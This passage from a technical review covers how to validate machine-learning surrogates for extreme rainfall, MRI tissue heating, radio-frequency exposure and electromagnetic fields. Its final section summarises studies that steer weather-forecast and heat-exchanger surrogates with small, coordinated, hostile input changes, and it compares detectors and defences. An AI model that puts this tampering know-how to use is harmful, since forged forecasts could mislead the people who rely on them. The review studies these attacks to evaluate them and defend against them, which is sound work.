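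Running a surrogate for longer reduces sampling error but not bias. Suppose the true 1-in-10,000-year depth is 300 mm, but ACE2 would give 240 mm even with an unlimited run. With a 15% standard error, a typical 95% interval is 169 to 311 mm, which includes the true depth. With 100 times as many simulated years, the interval shrinks to 233 to 247 mm, which excludes the true depth.

Small biases in rainfall depth also cause large errors in probability. In the middle row of the table, if real extremes are 10% deeper than the surrogate's, a spillway built for 273 mm would face a storm beyond its design about once in 2,900 years instead of once in 10,000.

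Repeating the 2001–2022 conditions creates a further error that longer runs cannot remove. The 10,560 simulated years use the ocean conditions from each of those 22 years 480 times. If a basin's worst storms need an unusual pattern of sea temperature that did not occur in that period, the simulation may never produce them.

ACE2 also inherits ERA5's rainfall biases, which tend to understate the heaviest local rain, particularly in the tropics. *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari, 2026) points this out and proposes briefly retraining an emulator of a climate model on better data. In a test that treated a high-resolution climate model as reality, retraining corrected much of the error in heavy rain, including in a warmer climate. The correction can be only as accurate as the new data.

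### Checking the bias against gauges and moisture

Gauge records are too short to test the 1-in-10,000-year depth at one site, but a validator can pool sites. Suppose 200 widely separated areas each have 100 years of data. If the surrogate is right, about 19 of them should have exceeded its 1,000-year depth at least once. If 40 have, the surrogate almost certainly underestimates how often extreme rain occurs. The test is weaker for the 10,000-year depth because only about two exceedances are expected. The validator should average several gauges over each grid cell, because rain at one point can be far heavier than the cell's average, and should count a storm that hits several areas only once.

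A moisture budget can show that a simulated storm is physically impossible, because nearly all the water in extreme rain comes from vapour that winds carry in. Suppose winds bring 500 kg of vapour per second across each metre of one side of a cell 100 km square. If all of it fell as rain in the cell, the depth would be 432 mm in a day, plus perhaps 50 mm from vapour already overhead. A surrogate that produced 600 mm in a day under those winds would violate conservation of water. Bouabid and colleagues found that their generative emulator occasionally produced excessively large events, partly because nothing in the method limits its output. The check cannot detect extreme storms that a surrogate fails to produce, which are the greater danger for a dam.

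### The grid and the river basin

At 40° north, one of ACE2's 1-degree cells covers about 9,500 km², but half of the high-hazard dams in the United States drain less than 20 km². If a thunderstorm drops 300 mm on 500 km² and the rest of the cell stays dry, the cell's average is 16 mm. The model's six-hour steps are also too long, since the whole Smethport storm would fit inside one. Paciorek and Cooley's rainfall depths could at best apply directly to basins of many thousands of square kilometres.

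Surrogates of storm-resolving models address this problem. X-SHiELD, a NOAA model, simulates the globe on a 3 km grid, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. Perkins, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *HiRO-ACE*, trained two networks on nine years of its output. A version of ACE2 simulates the weather at 100 km, and a diffusion model then fills in rain at 3 km. Given coarse fields from X-SHiELD, the diffusion model produced a 99.9999th-percentile rainfall rate only 78% as high as X-SHiELD's. Many of the extremes it missed were isolated storms over tropical oceans, which look moderate at 100 km.

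Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) report in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* that the second version came within 3% of that percentile. They changed the training noise to suit very large values, split the work between two networks, and trained on tropical regions eight times as often. The system uses about 0.3% of X-SHiELD's energy. Filling in one 16-degree square takes 12 minutes per simulated year, so 10,000 years would take 83 days on one processor.

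The 3% pools one year of rain from most of the globe, so a good match could hide a large error over the single basin that matters to a dam engineer. The model has also learned only X-SHiELD's climate of 2014–2022, and cannot yet simulate a warmer one. It fills in each six-hour step independently, so errors at successive steps may partly cancel in a three-day total, which would then vary too little. X-SHiELD also has errors. The National Academies warn that a fine grid doesn't guarantee realistic storms, because the simulated storms still depend on approximate formulas for cloud droplets and turbulence.

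Floods also depend on how wet the ground is before a storm. In the training data, soil moisture reflects past rain, but all the AI models tested in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* lost most of this memory. Engineers should therefore check any pre-storm soil moisture taken from such a model before using it.

### Letting the surrogate choose which runs to continue

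A surrogate can also help without supplying any of the rainfall. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used one to steer PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, toward rare heatwaves:

1. Start 400 PlaSim runs in early July with slightly different conditions.
2. Every five days, use the surrogate to make 100 quick forecasts from each run of the temperature in the first week of August.
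3. Once the runs have drifted apart, copy those with the hottest average forecasts and stop those with the coolest.
4. Nudge the copies so that they separate, continue them in PlaSim, and repeat.

Each run has a weight that corrects for the selection. In the simplest case, when a run is split into four copies, each copy gets a quarter of its weight. If one of the 400 runs is split this way and its copies are split again, each final copy represents a probability of 1 in 6,400. This lets researchers estimate very small probabilities from a few hundred runs.

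The team tested the method against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. The median of ten experiments gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were reliable only to about 50 years. Fitting a threshold curve to 400 ordinary runs gave an uncertainty up to four times larger than the method's at around 10,000 years. The method reduced computing by a factor of more than 100 for a 10,000-year heatwave in the US Midwest. Over France, the gain in precision of the probability estimates peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

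When run alone 50,000 times, the surrogate gave wrong return periods even for events that happen every decade or so. But it worked well as a guide because it only had to rank the runs, while PlaSim produced every heatwave and the weights corrected the probabilities. A poor ranking makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it on average. As with any weighted sampling, a single experiment can still miss a type of event that the surrogate ranks too low, so a validator should repeat the experiment and compare the results.

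The method does not protect against errors in the physical model. The team did not check PlaSim's heatwaves against real ones or test the method on rainfall. The surrogate must predict days in advance which simulation runs will produce dangerous weather, and this may be harder for a thunderstorm over a small basin than for a week of heat over France.

Computing time is another obstacle. Lancelin and colleagues say that ordinary sampling needs at least ten times as many simulated years as the return period, or 100,000 years for a 10,000-year storm. Cutting that a hundredfold would still leave 1,000 years to simulate, about 90 times the length of the X-SHiELD simulation, which was one of the longest ever run with a global storm-resolving model.

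## Testing electromagnetic surrogates on unseen patients, coils and positions

MRI staff have no instrument that measures peak local SAR, the quantity that limits many high-field scans, whereas a dam engineer can check a rainfall surrogate against a century of gauge records. Researchers therefore test MRI surrogates almost entirely against simulations, and the value of a test depends on how much the simulated bodies, coils and positions differ from those in training.

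### Local SAR and why a scanner cannot measure it

At each point in the tissue,

SAR = σ|E|²/ρ

where σ is the tissue's electrical conductivity, E is the root-mean-square electric field and ρ is the density. Safety assessors average this over 10 grams of tissue, a cube slightly more than 2 cm across. The highest such average anywhere in the body is the peak local SAR.

In a scanner with several transmit channels, E is the sum of the channels' fields, so it depends on their relative phases. Suppose eight channels would each produce a field of strength 1 at some point if used alone. If the eight fields are in phase, they add up to 8, and the SAR is 64 times that of a single channel. If their phases are random, the SAR is on average 8 times that of a single channel, although the total input power is the same in both cases. For each point, simulation software stores the products of the channels'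 fields in a small table, the Q-matrix, which a scanner can use to quickly calculate the SAR for any drive setting (the phases and amplitudes of the channels). The table is correct only for the body and position in the simulation. According to studies that Brink and colleagues cite, local SAR can vary by as much as 600% with the drive setting at a given power, and by up to 70% with the patient's anatomy and position.

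MRI can map only one rotating component of the magnetic field, B1+. In principle, Ampère's law gives the electric field from the magnetic field, but *Electrical Properties Tomography Based on B1 Maps in MRI* explains that the calculation needs every magnetic field component, how each one varies in space, and the tissue's conductivity and permittivity. *Feasibility study of subject‐specific, brain specific‐absorption‐rate maps retrieved from MRI data* tried the calculation on two volunteers in a 3-tesla scanner. The missing components made the specific absorption rate (SAR) too low, so the researchers multiplied it by correction factors from simulations, 1.79 for white matter and 3.08 for grey matter. The corrected maps correlated at only 0.5 with maps simulated for the same volunteers.

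### The limits and the generic body

The MRI safety standard, IEC 60601-2-33, limits SAR in a scanner's normal operating mode to 2 W/kg averaged over the whole body and 3.2 W/kg averaged over the head. It also limits local SAR, but *Feasibility study* points out that the local limits apply to local transmit coils, which sit close to one part of the body. For a volume coil, which surrounds the patient, the standard assumes the whole-body limit is enough. Most of the surrogates below are for 7-tesla scanners with local multichannel arrays, where scans often reach the local limit before the whole-body or head limit.

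Without a surrogate, the usual approach is to simulate one or a few generic bodies and add a margin for everyone else. Meliadò, Sbrizzi and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional safety margins for less conservative peak local SAR assessment*, measured how much this overestimates peak SAR. They had models of 23 people in an eight-channel array for imaging the prostate, and used a generic body, Duke, to predict each person's peak SAR at random phases. Duke was such a poor predictor that, at 1 watt per channel, the safe estimate stayed close to 3.8 W/kg whatever value Duke gave. That is the level that 99.9% of all combinations of body and phase setting did not exceed. On average, the safe estimate was 89% above the true peak. Taking the highest value among the other 22 bodies was hardly better, at 82%.

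An overestimate means a longer scan or a poorer image. A network that sees something of the actual patient should need a smaller margin.

### Three surrogates and their tests

Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2020) at University Medical Center Utrecht trained a network to predict the SAR map from the patient's B1+ map, which a scanner can measure. *A deep learning method for image-based subject-specific local SAR assessment* used the same 23 bodies with 250 phase settings each, 5,750 samples in all. The loss function penalised underestimates more than overestimates, but the network still underestimated the peak in 13% of cases, and it overestimated the peak by 15% on average. Each test used a network trained on the other 22 bodies, but the antenna array, the simulator and the part of the body were always the same.

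The Utrecht group also tested the network on drive settings unlike those in its training data, where all channels had equal amplitude. With equal amplitudes and random phases, its average overestimate after a safety margin was 41%, against 66% for a method that used the five most similar bodies. When the amplitudes varied too, the network's average overestimate rose to 75–76% and the other method's to 82–86%, so the network lost most of its advantage.

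Brink and colleagues kept the physics solver and used a network for the slow step before it, building a model of the patient's head. The network assigns each point in a standard anatomical scan to one of eight tissue types, and the solver then calculates the SAR. They tested the network on each of ten healthy volunteers after training it on the other nine. In a conventional single-channel coil, the peak SAR from the network's head model was within 3% of the value from a carefully prepared model, whereas the peak varied by 37% between volunteers. In an eight-channel coil, a margin of 6.3% prevented underestimates in 95% of 1,000 random drive settings per head. The generic approach overestimated the peak by 34% on average.

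The 95% figure does not show how the failures are distributed. Underestimates remained in about 500 of the 10,000 combinations of head and setting, and all of them could in principle belong to one volunteer. The test also used the same scanner and scan type throughout, and the same textbook tissue properties for both head models.

To account for movement during the scan, Blanter and colleagues convert the Q-matrices for the patient's original position into 64 ordinary SAR maps and use networks to predict how each map changes. Separate networks handle a 5 mm shift to the right, a 5 mm shift backwards and a 5-degree turn. For a shift of 20 mm right and 10 mm back, the program applies the first network four times and the second twice. They report that the safety margin fell from 2.14 to 1.3, but they tested this on only one body model, the pre-teen girl Billie, with 35 pulses at 11 positions.

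| Surrogate | Held out of training | Shared by training and test |
|---|---|---|
| SAR from B1+ maps (Utrecht) | Each of 23 bodies in turn | Antenna array, body region, simulator |
| Head model from one scan (Brink and colleagues) | Each of 10 volunteers in turn | Scanner, scan type, tissue properties, good health |
| Effect of head movement (Blanter and colleagues) | One body, and movements larger than 5 mm | Coil, simulator, exact SAR model at the start |

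Blanter and colleagues also found no significant difference between the predicted and true peaks using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This is weak evidence of safety because the test compares only the overall distributions, so it could give the same result if the network had predicted high peaks for the wrong cases. The test also assumes that the 385 results are independent, although they all come from one body.

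### A safety factor from 20 bodies

Suppose a validator takes 20 bodies not used in training, simulates each at the drive settings and positions the scanner will use, and records each body's largest ratio of true to predicted peak SAR. The highest of these 20 ratios is 1.3. If the next patient is comparable with the 20, each of the 21 people is equally likely to have the highest ratio, which is the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. A safety factor of 1.3 therefore leaves at most a 1-in-21 chance, about 4.8%, that the next patient's ratio exceeds it.

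With a local limit of 10 W/kg, this factor of 1.3 would make the scanner stop at a prediction of about 7.7 W/kg. The factor covers only the difference between the surrogate and the simulator. If the true value in a real patient can be 20% above the simulator's, the combined factor is 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56, and the scanner must stop at a prediction of 6.4 W/kg.

To claim a 1-in-1,000 chance by counting alone, the validator needs 999 bodies and must use the highest ratio among them. The simulations would take about 17 days at the 25 minutes per head that Brink and colleagues needed. Collecting scans of 999 suitably varied people and turning them into body models would take much longer.

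The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail. If the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.14, the highest of 20 ratios is typically about 1.3, and one patient in 1,000 exceeds 1.54. If the validator estimated the mean and standard deviation from 20 bodies, allowing for that uncertainty raises the 1.54 to 1.67. A distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) gives 2.03, even without that allowance. Twenty bodies are too few to show reliably which shape is right, so the result can depend more on the assumed shape than on the data.

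The same argument applies to Blanter and colleagues' factor of 1.3, which comes from one body, Billie. The next comparable body has up to a 1-in-2 chance of exceeding it, and adding more pulses and positions for Billie would not change that.

### Margins that vary with the prediction

A single multiplier is a crude correction. In the Utrecht data, a factor of 1.62 was enough to cover all 5,750 samples, but the most extreme sample determined its size. For a prediction of 3 W/kg it gives 4.9 W/kg, although 99.9% of the true values were below 3.8. Meliadò, Sbrizzi and colleagues therefore fitted a probability distribution to the pairs of predicted and true peaks. For each prediction p, they chose the corrected value c that satisfies

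P(true peak > c | prediction = p) = 0.1%

This conditional margin reduced the network's average overestimate by almost 30% compared with a fixed factor capped at 3.8 W/kg. It also gave more protection when predictions were low, where the fixed factor failed more than 0.1% of the time. For a method whose predictions contain no information about the patient, such as the generic body at random phases, the corrected value is close to the population's upper bound whatever the prediction.

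The 0.1% failure rate has much weaker support than the 23,000 test cases suggest. Meliadò, Sbrizzi and colleagues set the margin using 250 drive settings for each of 23 bodies, then tested it on 1,000 other settings for each of the same bodies. The test therefore included no new people, and they assume that the 23 bodies represent all patients. If one patient in 50 had an unusual build for which half of all settings exceeded the margin, the overall failure rate would be at least 1%, ten times the stated rate. A sample of 23 people would still have a 63% chance of including nobody with that build.

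The calculation also assumes that the scanner's settings follow the same distribution as the test's. In the runs that varied amplitudes, the researchers made every setting equally likely, which they acknowledge is probably not how real pulse design works. The validator should instead simulate the pulses that the design software selects, which tend to be those the network underestimates.

### Body size, age and disease

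Blanter and colleagues repeated part of their test with other bodies held out of training. After a 10 mm backward shift, the average error in the SAR maps was between 5.6% and 7.4% for three of the bodies. It was 12.2% for the fourth, an obese man with a body mass index of 36, because the networks had seen only bodies with an index of 22.4 or less. Ignoring the movement gave an error of at least 28% for every body, so the networks still helped. But the safety factor of 1.3 is based on Billie, and the obese model might need a larger one.

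Even this test probably understates the effect of size. The researchers shrank two of the bodies, including the obese man, to 90% of their original size so they would fit inside the coil at every position. A validator should include heads that barely fit, and report results for large patients, children and elderly people separately.

None of these studies describes a test on patients with disease. A tumour, swelling or a cavity left by surgery changes the distribution of water, and so the conductivity. Brink and colleagues' network could mislabel this abnormal tissue as one of its eight tissue types. The validator can place simulated lesions of different sizes in the held-out heads, run the simulator, and check whether the surrogate's peak changes by the same amount and in the same place as the simulator's.

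### Implants

Surrogates need separate validation for patients with metal implants. A deep brain stimulator has wires that run under the skin from a device in the chest to electrodes in the brain. The wires can pick up radio energy like an antenna and release it into much less than 10 grams of tissue around the electrode tips. Absorbed energy averaged over 10 grams can therefore look acceptable while a few cubic millimetres of brain overheat, so the quantity to validate is the temperature rise at the tip.

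That rise depends strongly on the wire's length and path, and on its position in the scanner's electric field. A validator must therefore hold out whole wire paths as well as whole patients. Randomly splitting many positions of one wire would leak information between the training and test sets, as would randomly splitting the slices of one head. The test set should also include loops near the skull, wires left from earlier operations, and both broken and intact wires, unless the context of use excludes them. A surrogate trained on bodies without implants should not be used for these patients.

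### Tissue properties

All the simulators above use standard tissue properties, though a real patient's can differ. A 20% increase in conductivity would raise SAR by 20% if the electric field stayed the same, but the field changes too, which can partly offset the increase or add to it. Brink and colleagues cite evidence that local SAR depends mainly on the shape and arrangement of electrically different tissues, and less on their exact properties.

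A validator can test how a surrogate handles differences in tissue properties by simulating each held-out body several times, varying conductivity and permittivity within the range that laboratories have measured. The Utrecht network might follow these changes because they also alter the B1+ map. A head model built from an anatomical scan cannot show them, because the solver assigns the same values to everyone's grey matter, so the safety factor for that method should cover the variation.

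### New coils and misplaced confidence

If a surrogate could flag an unfamiliar coil, staff could discard its prediction. The Utrecht group built a version of the network that also estimates its own uncertainty by combining an estimate of the noise in the data with the spread of 50 Monte Carlo dropout predictions. *Uncertainty Estimation of Subject-Specific Local SAR Assessment by Bayesian Deep Learning* (Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2021) tested it on five coil and body setups missing from its training data. The predictions were worse for head arrays, which differ most from the prostate array, but the estimated uncertainty rose with the errors. The researchers concluded that the network could estimate its uncertainty correctly even for setups it was not trained on.

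Their next studies contradicted this. In *Detection of Samples Out of Training Distribution* (2022), Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues examined the same problem with four deliberately abnormal pelvis models, including one made entirely of fat and one with fat and muscle swapped. A rule that rejected predictions with high estimated uncertainty caught fewer than 1% of these cases. It also missed almost all the cases in which a familiar type of array surrounded the Duke body model, which did not fit the antennas well.

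They then added a consistency check. A second network works backwards from the predicted SAR map to the B1+ map, and the software rejects the prediction if the result differs too much from the B1+ map that the scanner measured. This caught nearly all the unfamiliar arrays. Among the abnormal bodies, it caught more than 90% of cases for the all-fat model, 37% for the one with fat and muscle exchanged, 30% for the one without back muscle, and only a few for the all-muscle one. The errors in the missed cases were only slightly larger than usual, which makes the misses less worrying, but four invented bodies are too few to establish that this will always be true.

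Meliadò, Mandija and colleagues (2024), in *Local SAR and Uncertainty Estimation for Brain Imaging by Bayesian Deep Learning*, repeated the coil test for the brain, with 20 head models and 1,000 settings for each. On held-out heads in the training coil, with a safety factor of 1.32, the underestimation rate was 0.1% and the average overestimate was 44%. In a birdcage coil (a cylinder of conducting rungs), which was absent from training, accuracy fell and the stated uncertainty did not rise to match. Validators should therefore not assume that a surrogate works for a coil design until simulations of held-out bodies in that coil show that it does.

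A surrogate also needs new validation when the field strength changes, because that changes the wavelength and therefore where the fields add up. The Utrecht group trained a separate network for body scans at 3 tesla, using male and female models that included the arms. Meliadò, Kikken and colleagues report in *Deep Learning-Based Local SAR Assessment for Body Imaging at 3T* that the network considerably underestimated peak local SAR in some cases.

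### Position and movement

Blanter and colleagues' networks can be chained to cover large movements, but errors accumulate as they do in a rollout, with each network adding about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers measured this by chaining networks whose movements cancel out, such as 5 mm right and then 5 mm left, and comparing the result with the starting map. The error was about 3.2% after two networks. After eight it was 18.6%, more than the 12% that 1.5 points per network would predict.

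Patients rarely move in exact steps of 5 mm. When the head moved 4 mm and the program applied the 5 mm network, the error was 3.8%, compared with 12.2% without correction. The study leaves out movement toward the head or feet, nodding and sideways tilting, because earlier work found that local SAR changes most when the head shifts sideways, forwards or backwards. But patients do nod, so a validator would need at least a few simulations of each omitted movement, both alone and combined with a shift.

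The method also assumes that the scanner has the correct SAR model for the patient's starting position. A hospital would have to get that model from a generic body or another surrogate, and that model's error would carry into every later update. The test should therefore run the two surrogates together on the same held-out patients.

### Checks in living people

In *Experimental Validation of Subject-Specific Local SAR Assessment by Deep Learning* (Meliadò, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2019), the Utrecht group tested an early version of its network on four volunteers who were not in the training set. The network predicted SAR from B1+ maps measured in the scanner, at two phase settings per person. Most predictions were 2% to 21% above the reference, and one was 2% below it.

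The reference SAR came from a simulation. The researchers built a body model of each volunteer from three tissues (fat, muscle and skin), adjusted the simulated drive setting until the B1+ map resembled the measured one, and then calculated the SAR. This was a useful test of whether a network trained on synthetic images can handle real ones, with their noise and missing regions. It cannot reveal errors that the training and reference simulations share, such as a wrong conductivity for muscle. The four volunteers were healthy, with body mass indices of 21 to 27, and a sample of four supports only a 1-in-5 claim by the counting rule.

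Agreement between simulated and measured B1+ has a similar weakness. Two bodies can have nearly the same B1+ map but different electric fields, especially near tissue boundaries, where the electric field can jump while the magnetic field stays smooth. A poor match is a reason to stop, while a good match shows that the coil model, power calibration and patient position are about right but doesn't confirm the peak SAR.

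Physical test objects, called phantoms, allow a more direct check of the simulator. Brink and colleagues validated their birdcage coil model with a head-sized phantom, in which they could measure heating as well as B1+. Phantoms are less useful for testing the surrogate, because a uniform container of liquid or gel is very different from the human anatomy in the network's training data. The validator can use the phantom to establish the simulator's margin, then test the surrogate against the simulator on realistic bodies.

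### Exposure from Wi-Fi and mobile networks

Surrogates also estimate people's exposure to transmitters outside hospitals. Liu, Lesselier and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate modeling of indoor down-link human exposure*, predicted the whole-body SAR of one standing figure in a room with a Wi-Fi box. Each simulation took about three hours, so they ran 350 and fitted a polynomial chaos expansion, which is a sum of polynomials in the six position variables. One fitting method kept 308 of about 8,000 possible terms. Its internal cross-validation score was close to 1, where 1 is a perfect model, but its score on simulations kept out of the fitting was below 0.16, little better than always predicting the average. They had used the internal score to choose the terms, so it no longer measured accuracy.

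Better inputs helped more than a better algorithm. Replacing the absolute positions of the box and the person with their relative positions raised the other fitting method's score on properly held-out data from 0.68 to 0.90. The tests still held out only positions. The study used one body and ignored reflections from the walls, and some predicted SAR values were negative, which is physically impossible.

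For exposure across a city, analysts have traditionally used kriging, a form of Gaussian-process interpolation between measurements. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *B-ExposNet*, compared it with a Bayesian neural network that uses maps of buildings and antennas. They trained mainly on measurements from a car driven around Lyon and the town of Massy, and tested on a continuous stretch of a route in Paris:

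| Result on the Paris route | Neural network | Kriging |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error | 28% | 80% |
| Measurements inside the 95% band | 79% | 92% |
| Average width of the band | 0.85 V/m | 2.19 V/m |

The network is more accurate but overconfident. One likely cause is that its uncertainty band covers only the uncertainty in the network's weights, not the random scatter that its statistical model assumes. The network also underestimated the highest exposures, which matter most when checking a legal limit, although its band widened there.

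The 168 test points are also not independent. They are 50 m apart, and the value at each is an average over a square 400 m wide, so neighbouring points share most of their data. The route is about 8.4 km long and fits only about 21 non-overlapping squares. Because the training set included 82 points from elsewhere in Paris, the result does not show how the network would perform in a new city.

### Neural solvers for Maxwell's equations

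Some developers aim for a general surrogate that predicts the electromagnetic field in any arrangement of materials. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From random patterns to nanophotonic structures*, trained networks on 5,001 random patterns, each with 140 values of permittivity. Their random split could put the same pattern in both the training and test sets with slightly different permittivity, so it was a weak test of new shapes. They therefore also tested the networks on structures from other sources, including lenses designed by optimisation. Their best network had an average field error of 1.4% to 7.6% across these sets. The error was larger for patterns coarser than those in training.

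This is good evidence of transfer to new shapes, but only in two dimensions, at one wavelength and with one direction of illumination. The materials also absorbed no energy. Since SAR measures energy absorption, the test does not show whether such a network could predict heating in tissue.

*Physics-informed Neural Operators for Predicting 3D Electromagnetic Fields Transformed by Metasurfaces* (Furat, Gogineni and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-dimensional network trained with an added penalty for violating Maxwell's equations. It ran 67 times faster than the simulator, with errors of 6.1% in the magnetic field and 10.2% in the electric field. The simulated materials were also non-absorbing. Even if the same accuracy carried over to a patient, an electric field 10% too low at the hottest point would make the SAR estimate 19% too low, because SAR depends on the square of the field.

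## Testing sensitivity to small and hostile input changes

A surrogate can pass tests on new patients, coils and climates and still make large errors when one of its inputs changes slightly. The change may come from a noisy sensor, a search for the best design, or someone who wants a false forecast. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the surrogate produce a large error.

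The correct output usually changes when the input does. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a tiny difference in the starting state can produce different weather two weeks later, and a good surrogate should reproduce that. A surrogate is therefore fragile only if a small input change makes its output diverge from the simulator's when both receive the same changed input.

### Why a fixed answer misleads

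Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, turns this definition into a score (this is a different Sun from the author of the cyclone experiments). Let s(x) be the surrogate's answer for input x, m(x) the simulator's, and δ a small change. Researchers have used three scores:

- the change in the surrogate's own answer, ‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖
- the distance from the simulator's old answer, ‖s(x + δ) − m(x)‖
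- the model-solver error, ‖s(x + δ) − m(x + δ)‖

Suppose the simulator's output is 10x and x rises by 0.1, so the correct output rises by 1. A perfect surrogate scores 1 on the first two measures, which makes it look fragile, and 0 on the third, the model-solver error. A surrogate that ignores the change and repeats the output that was correct for the original input scores 0, 0 and 1, so only the model-solver error ranks the two surrogates correctly.

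Fixed answers also cause searches to miss real faults. Sun used each score to search for harmful input changes on Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, then measured the error between the surrogate and the solver on the inputs each search found. Searches based on the first two scores ended with an average error of about 0.1, however large a change Sun allowed. The search that reran the simulator at every step found an error of 0.13 for the smallest changes and 0.73 for changes eight times larger.

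For a very small change h to a single input, half the squared error e = s − m grows by about

e × (s′ − m′) × h

where s′ and m′ are the slopes of the two outputs. The surrogate therefore has to match the simulator's sensitivity as well as its value. A surrogate with a small slope is not robust if the simulator's slope is large.

### Neural operators in a heat exchanger

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested four neural operators that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger similar to those studied for advanced nuclear reactors. The 102 inputs were the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heating at 100 points along the wall. On 310 ordinary test cases, the networks' errors were 1.3% to 1.5%. A search program replaced a few inputs with other values, each within one standard deviation of the training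 average. In the worst cases, the output changed by 37% to 63%, depending on the network. Replacing one input changed the output by more than 30% in 9% to 25% of cases, and all of those outputs passed a standard check for unusual values.

Roy and colleagues measured these changes from each network's original prediction, so the figures also count changes that were correct responses to the new input. For three of the four networks, every successful single-input change altered the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid, which do affect the whole flow. Pressure loss in a channel grows roughly with the square of the speed. Replacing 4.0 m/s with 4.77 m/s, which the rules allowed, should raise it by about 42%, so the simulator's answer might also have changed by more than 30%. Random changes rarely had this effect, but this is weak evidence of fragility because a random pick from 102 inputs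 seldom selects the speed.

Roy and colleagues also prove that an accurate neural operator inherits the sensitivity of the system it imitates, and they call the resulting vulnerability intrinsic. By the model-solver definition, a good surrogate should inherit that sensitivity.

The evidence against the fourth network, S-DeepONet, is stronger. It reads the wall heating in order from one end, and the search concentrated on the last few points. Changing three inputs moved its output by more than 30% in 94.5% of cases, though the heating at three points in a hundred should not matter that much. But the altered profiles would be easy to spot, because every heating profile in the training data was a smooth sine curve. A spike at one point is out-of-distribution even when its value is within the normal range.

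### Attacks on weather surrogates

Three studies altered the inputs of weather surrogates to produce a false forecast chosen in advance. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacked GenCast. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) attacked a regional model and a simplified version of FourCastNet, and *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked FourCastNet itself. All three assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model, which is realistic because many developers publish their models.

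| | Imgrund and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Arif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Global starting state, by someone controlling one satellite | Recent temperature, rain or sunlight on the model's grid | Starting temperature, worldwide or over South America |
| Reported size | Noise up to 0.25% of the usual error of a short-range forecast | About 0.2 °C on average, for global temperature | 10.5% to 56.5% of the size of random noise |
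| Effect | Average shifts of 24.6 °C, 111 km/h of wind or 221 mm of rain in 12 hours | Temperature moved most of the way to a target 9–10 °C off; rain no closer than with random noise | Global temperature close to the target; regional attack missed it |
| Share detected | 0.2% to 3% | 7% to 95%, depending on the detector | Not tested |

None of the studies reports a simple success rate. The nearest figure comes from Imgrund and colleagues, who tested GenCast on 100 cities, each with a random date in 2022. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough to make it forecast extreme heat or wind two days ahead, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. Their abstract says less than 0.1% of the measurements were changed, but the percentages in the experiments are the size of the noise, not the share of measurements altered.

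Small hostile changes to the inputs can have a large effect because they are coordinated. Suppose an output is the sum of n inputs, and each input changes by ε. If the signs are random, the output typically changes by √n × ε. If all the changes have the same sign, it changes by n × ε, which is √n times as much. GenCast's starting state has more than 5 million values, so coordinated changes could have about 2,200 times the effect of random ones.

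A physics-based model would also respond to a coordinated change to its input. The three studies measured how far the surrogate's forecast moved, but none reports a physics-based forecast from the same altered state. They therefore show that an attacker can steer these surrogates, but not that the surrogates are more fragile than the models they might replace.

The change in the study by Arif and colleagues is also much larger than it sounds, because they compare it with noise added to all 20 variables over the whole globe, while the attack altered only near-surface temperature. The average change across the altered values is about 0.6 standard deviations for South America and 0.76 worldwide. Deng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 21 °C for global temperature, so these changes are roughly 12 °C and 16 °C, which a forecast centre would notice.

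Detection is harder for the other two attacks. Imgrund and colleagues checked for noise above the normal level, which was known exactly, and caught at most 3% of altered states. A test for patterns in the noise might do better. The best of Deng and colleagues' three detectors caught 95% of altered inputs, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the detector flagged about half of the clean ones. At that rate, a centre that starts four forecasts a day would get about two false alarms a day.

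### How realistic the threat is

Imgrund and colleagues set a conservative limit on the size of the change. About 100 weather satellites feed ECMWF's system, so one of them should account for more than 0.25% of the uncertainty. But they also let the attacker choose every value on the merged grid, which someone controlling a satellite cannot do. A satellite reports measurements along its track, and data assimilation dilutes them with other data and spreads their influence over neighbouring cells. Quality checks also discard readings that differ too much from the forecast.

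An attacker would also have to predict the merged state, because the most effective change depends on it and forecasters compute it only after collecting the observations. Centres issue new forecasts several times a day, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until somebody acted on it. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 cyberattack on NOAA that disrupted satellite images, but interrupting a data feed is far easier than altering it in a coordinated way without anyone noticing.

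Running a physics-based forecast alongside the surrogate gives some protection against hostile input changes. Imgrund and colleagues warn that centres might run this check only when the surrogate predicts an extreme event, and so miss an attack that hides one. In one experiment, they made the 2006 European heatwave disappear from GenCast's forecast. A forecaster would question the resulting summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, but a more careful attacker could choose believable ones.

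Only a state or a similarly capable group could plausibly threaten today's forecasts by tampering with their inputs. The threat would grow if centres adopted surrogates that read raw observations directly, because no separate merging step would dilute the tampered data.

### What the defences gained and cost

Training on altered inputs helps if the simulator supplies the new answers. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, compared five ways of training a network on Burgers' equation, each with 600 simulations. They attacked each network by adding a bump to the input and scored it against the simulator's answer for the same altered input:

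| Training method | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps in 60% of the training inputs | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising layer | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
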